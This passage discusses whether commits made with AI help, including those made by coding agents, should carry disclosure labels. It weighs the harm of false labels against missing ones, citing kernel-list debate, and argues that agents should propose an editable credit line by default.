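A wrong label can also be worse than none. A reviewer who cares whether AI was used can ask the contributor if there is no label, but a false label makes asking seem unnecessary. The contributor may not learn of the label until someone has rejected the patch.

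Supporters of disclosure reply that a missing label can also mislead, because people will read an unmarked commit as human work in a project that expects labels. Laurent Pinchart argued on the kernel list that a project should set clear expectations even if some contributors ignore them. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) adds that without labels in the history, nobody will be able to tell whether a serious defect came from an LLM. The kernel's cover letters only partly solve this problem, because they help the reviewer during review but are not normally part of the commit that a later investigator will read.

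For agents that make their own commits, the case for disclosure by default is stronger than the case against it. There is no doubt that the agent was involved, and it can show the user the message before committing. An editor that has to infer where the code came from will sometimes be wrong, so it should at least put its proposed credit line in the commit message box. Users then wouldn't have to remember to add the line, and they could still change or delete it before committing.
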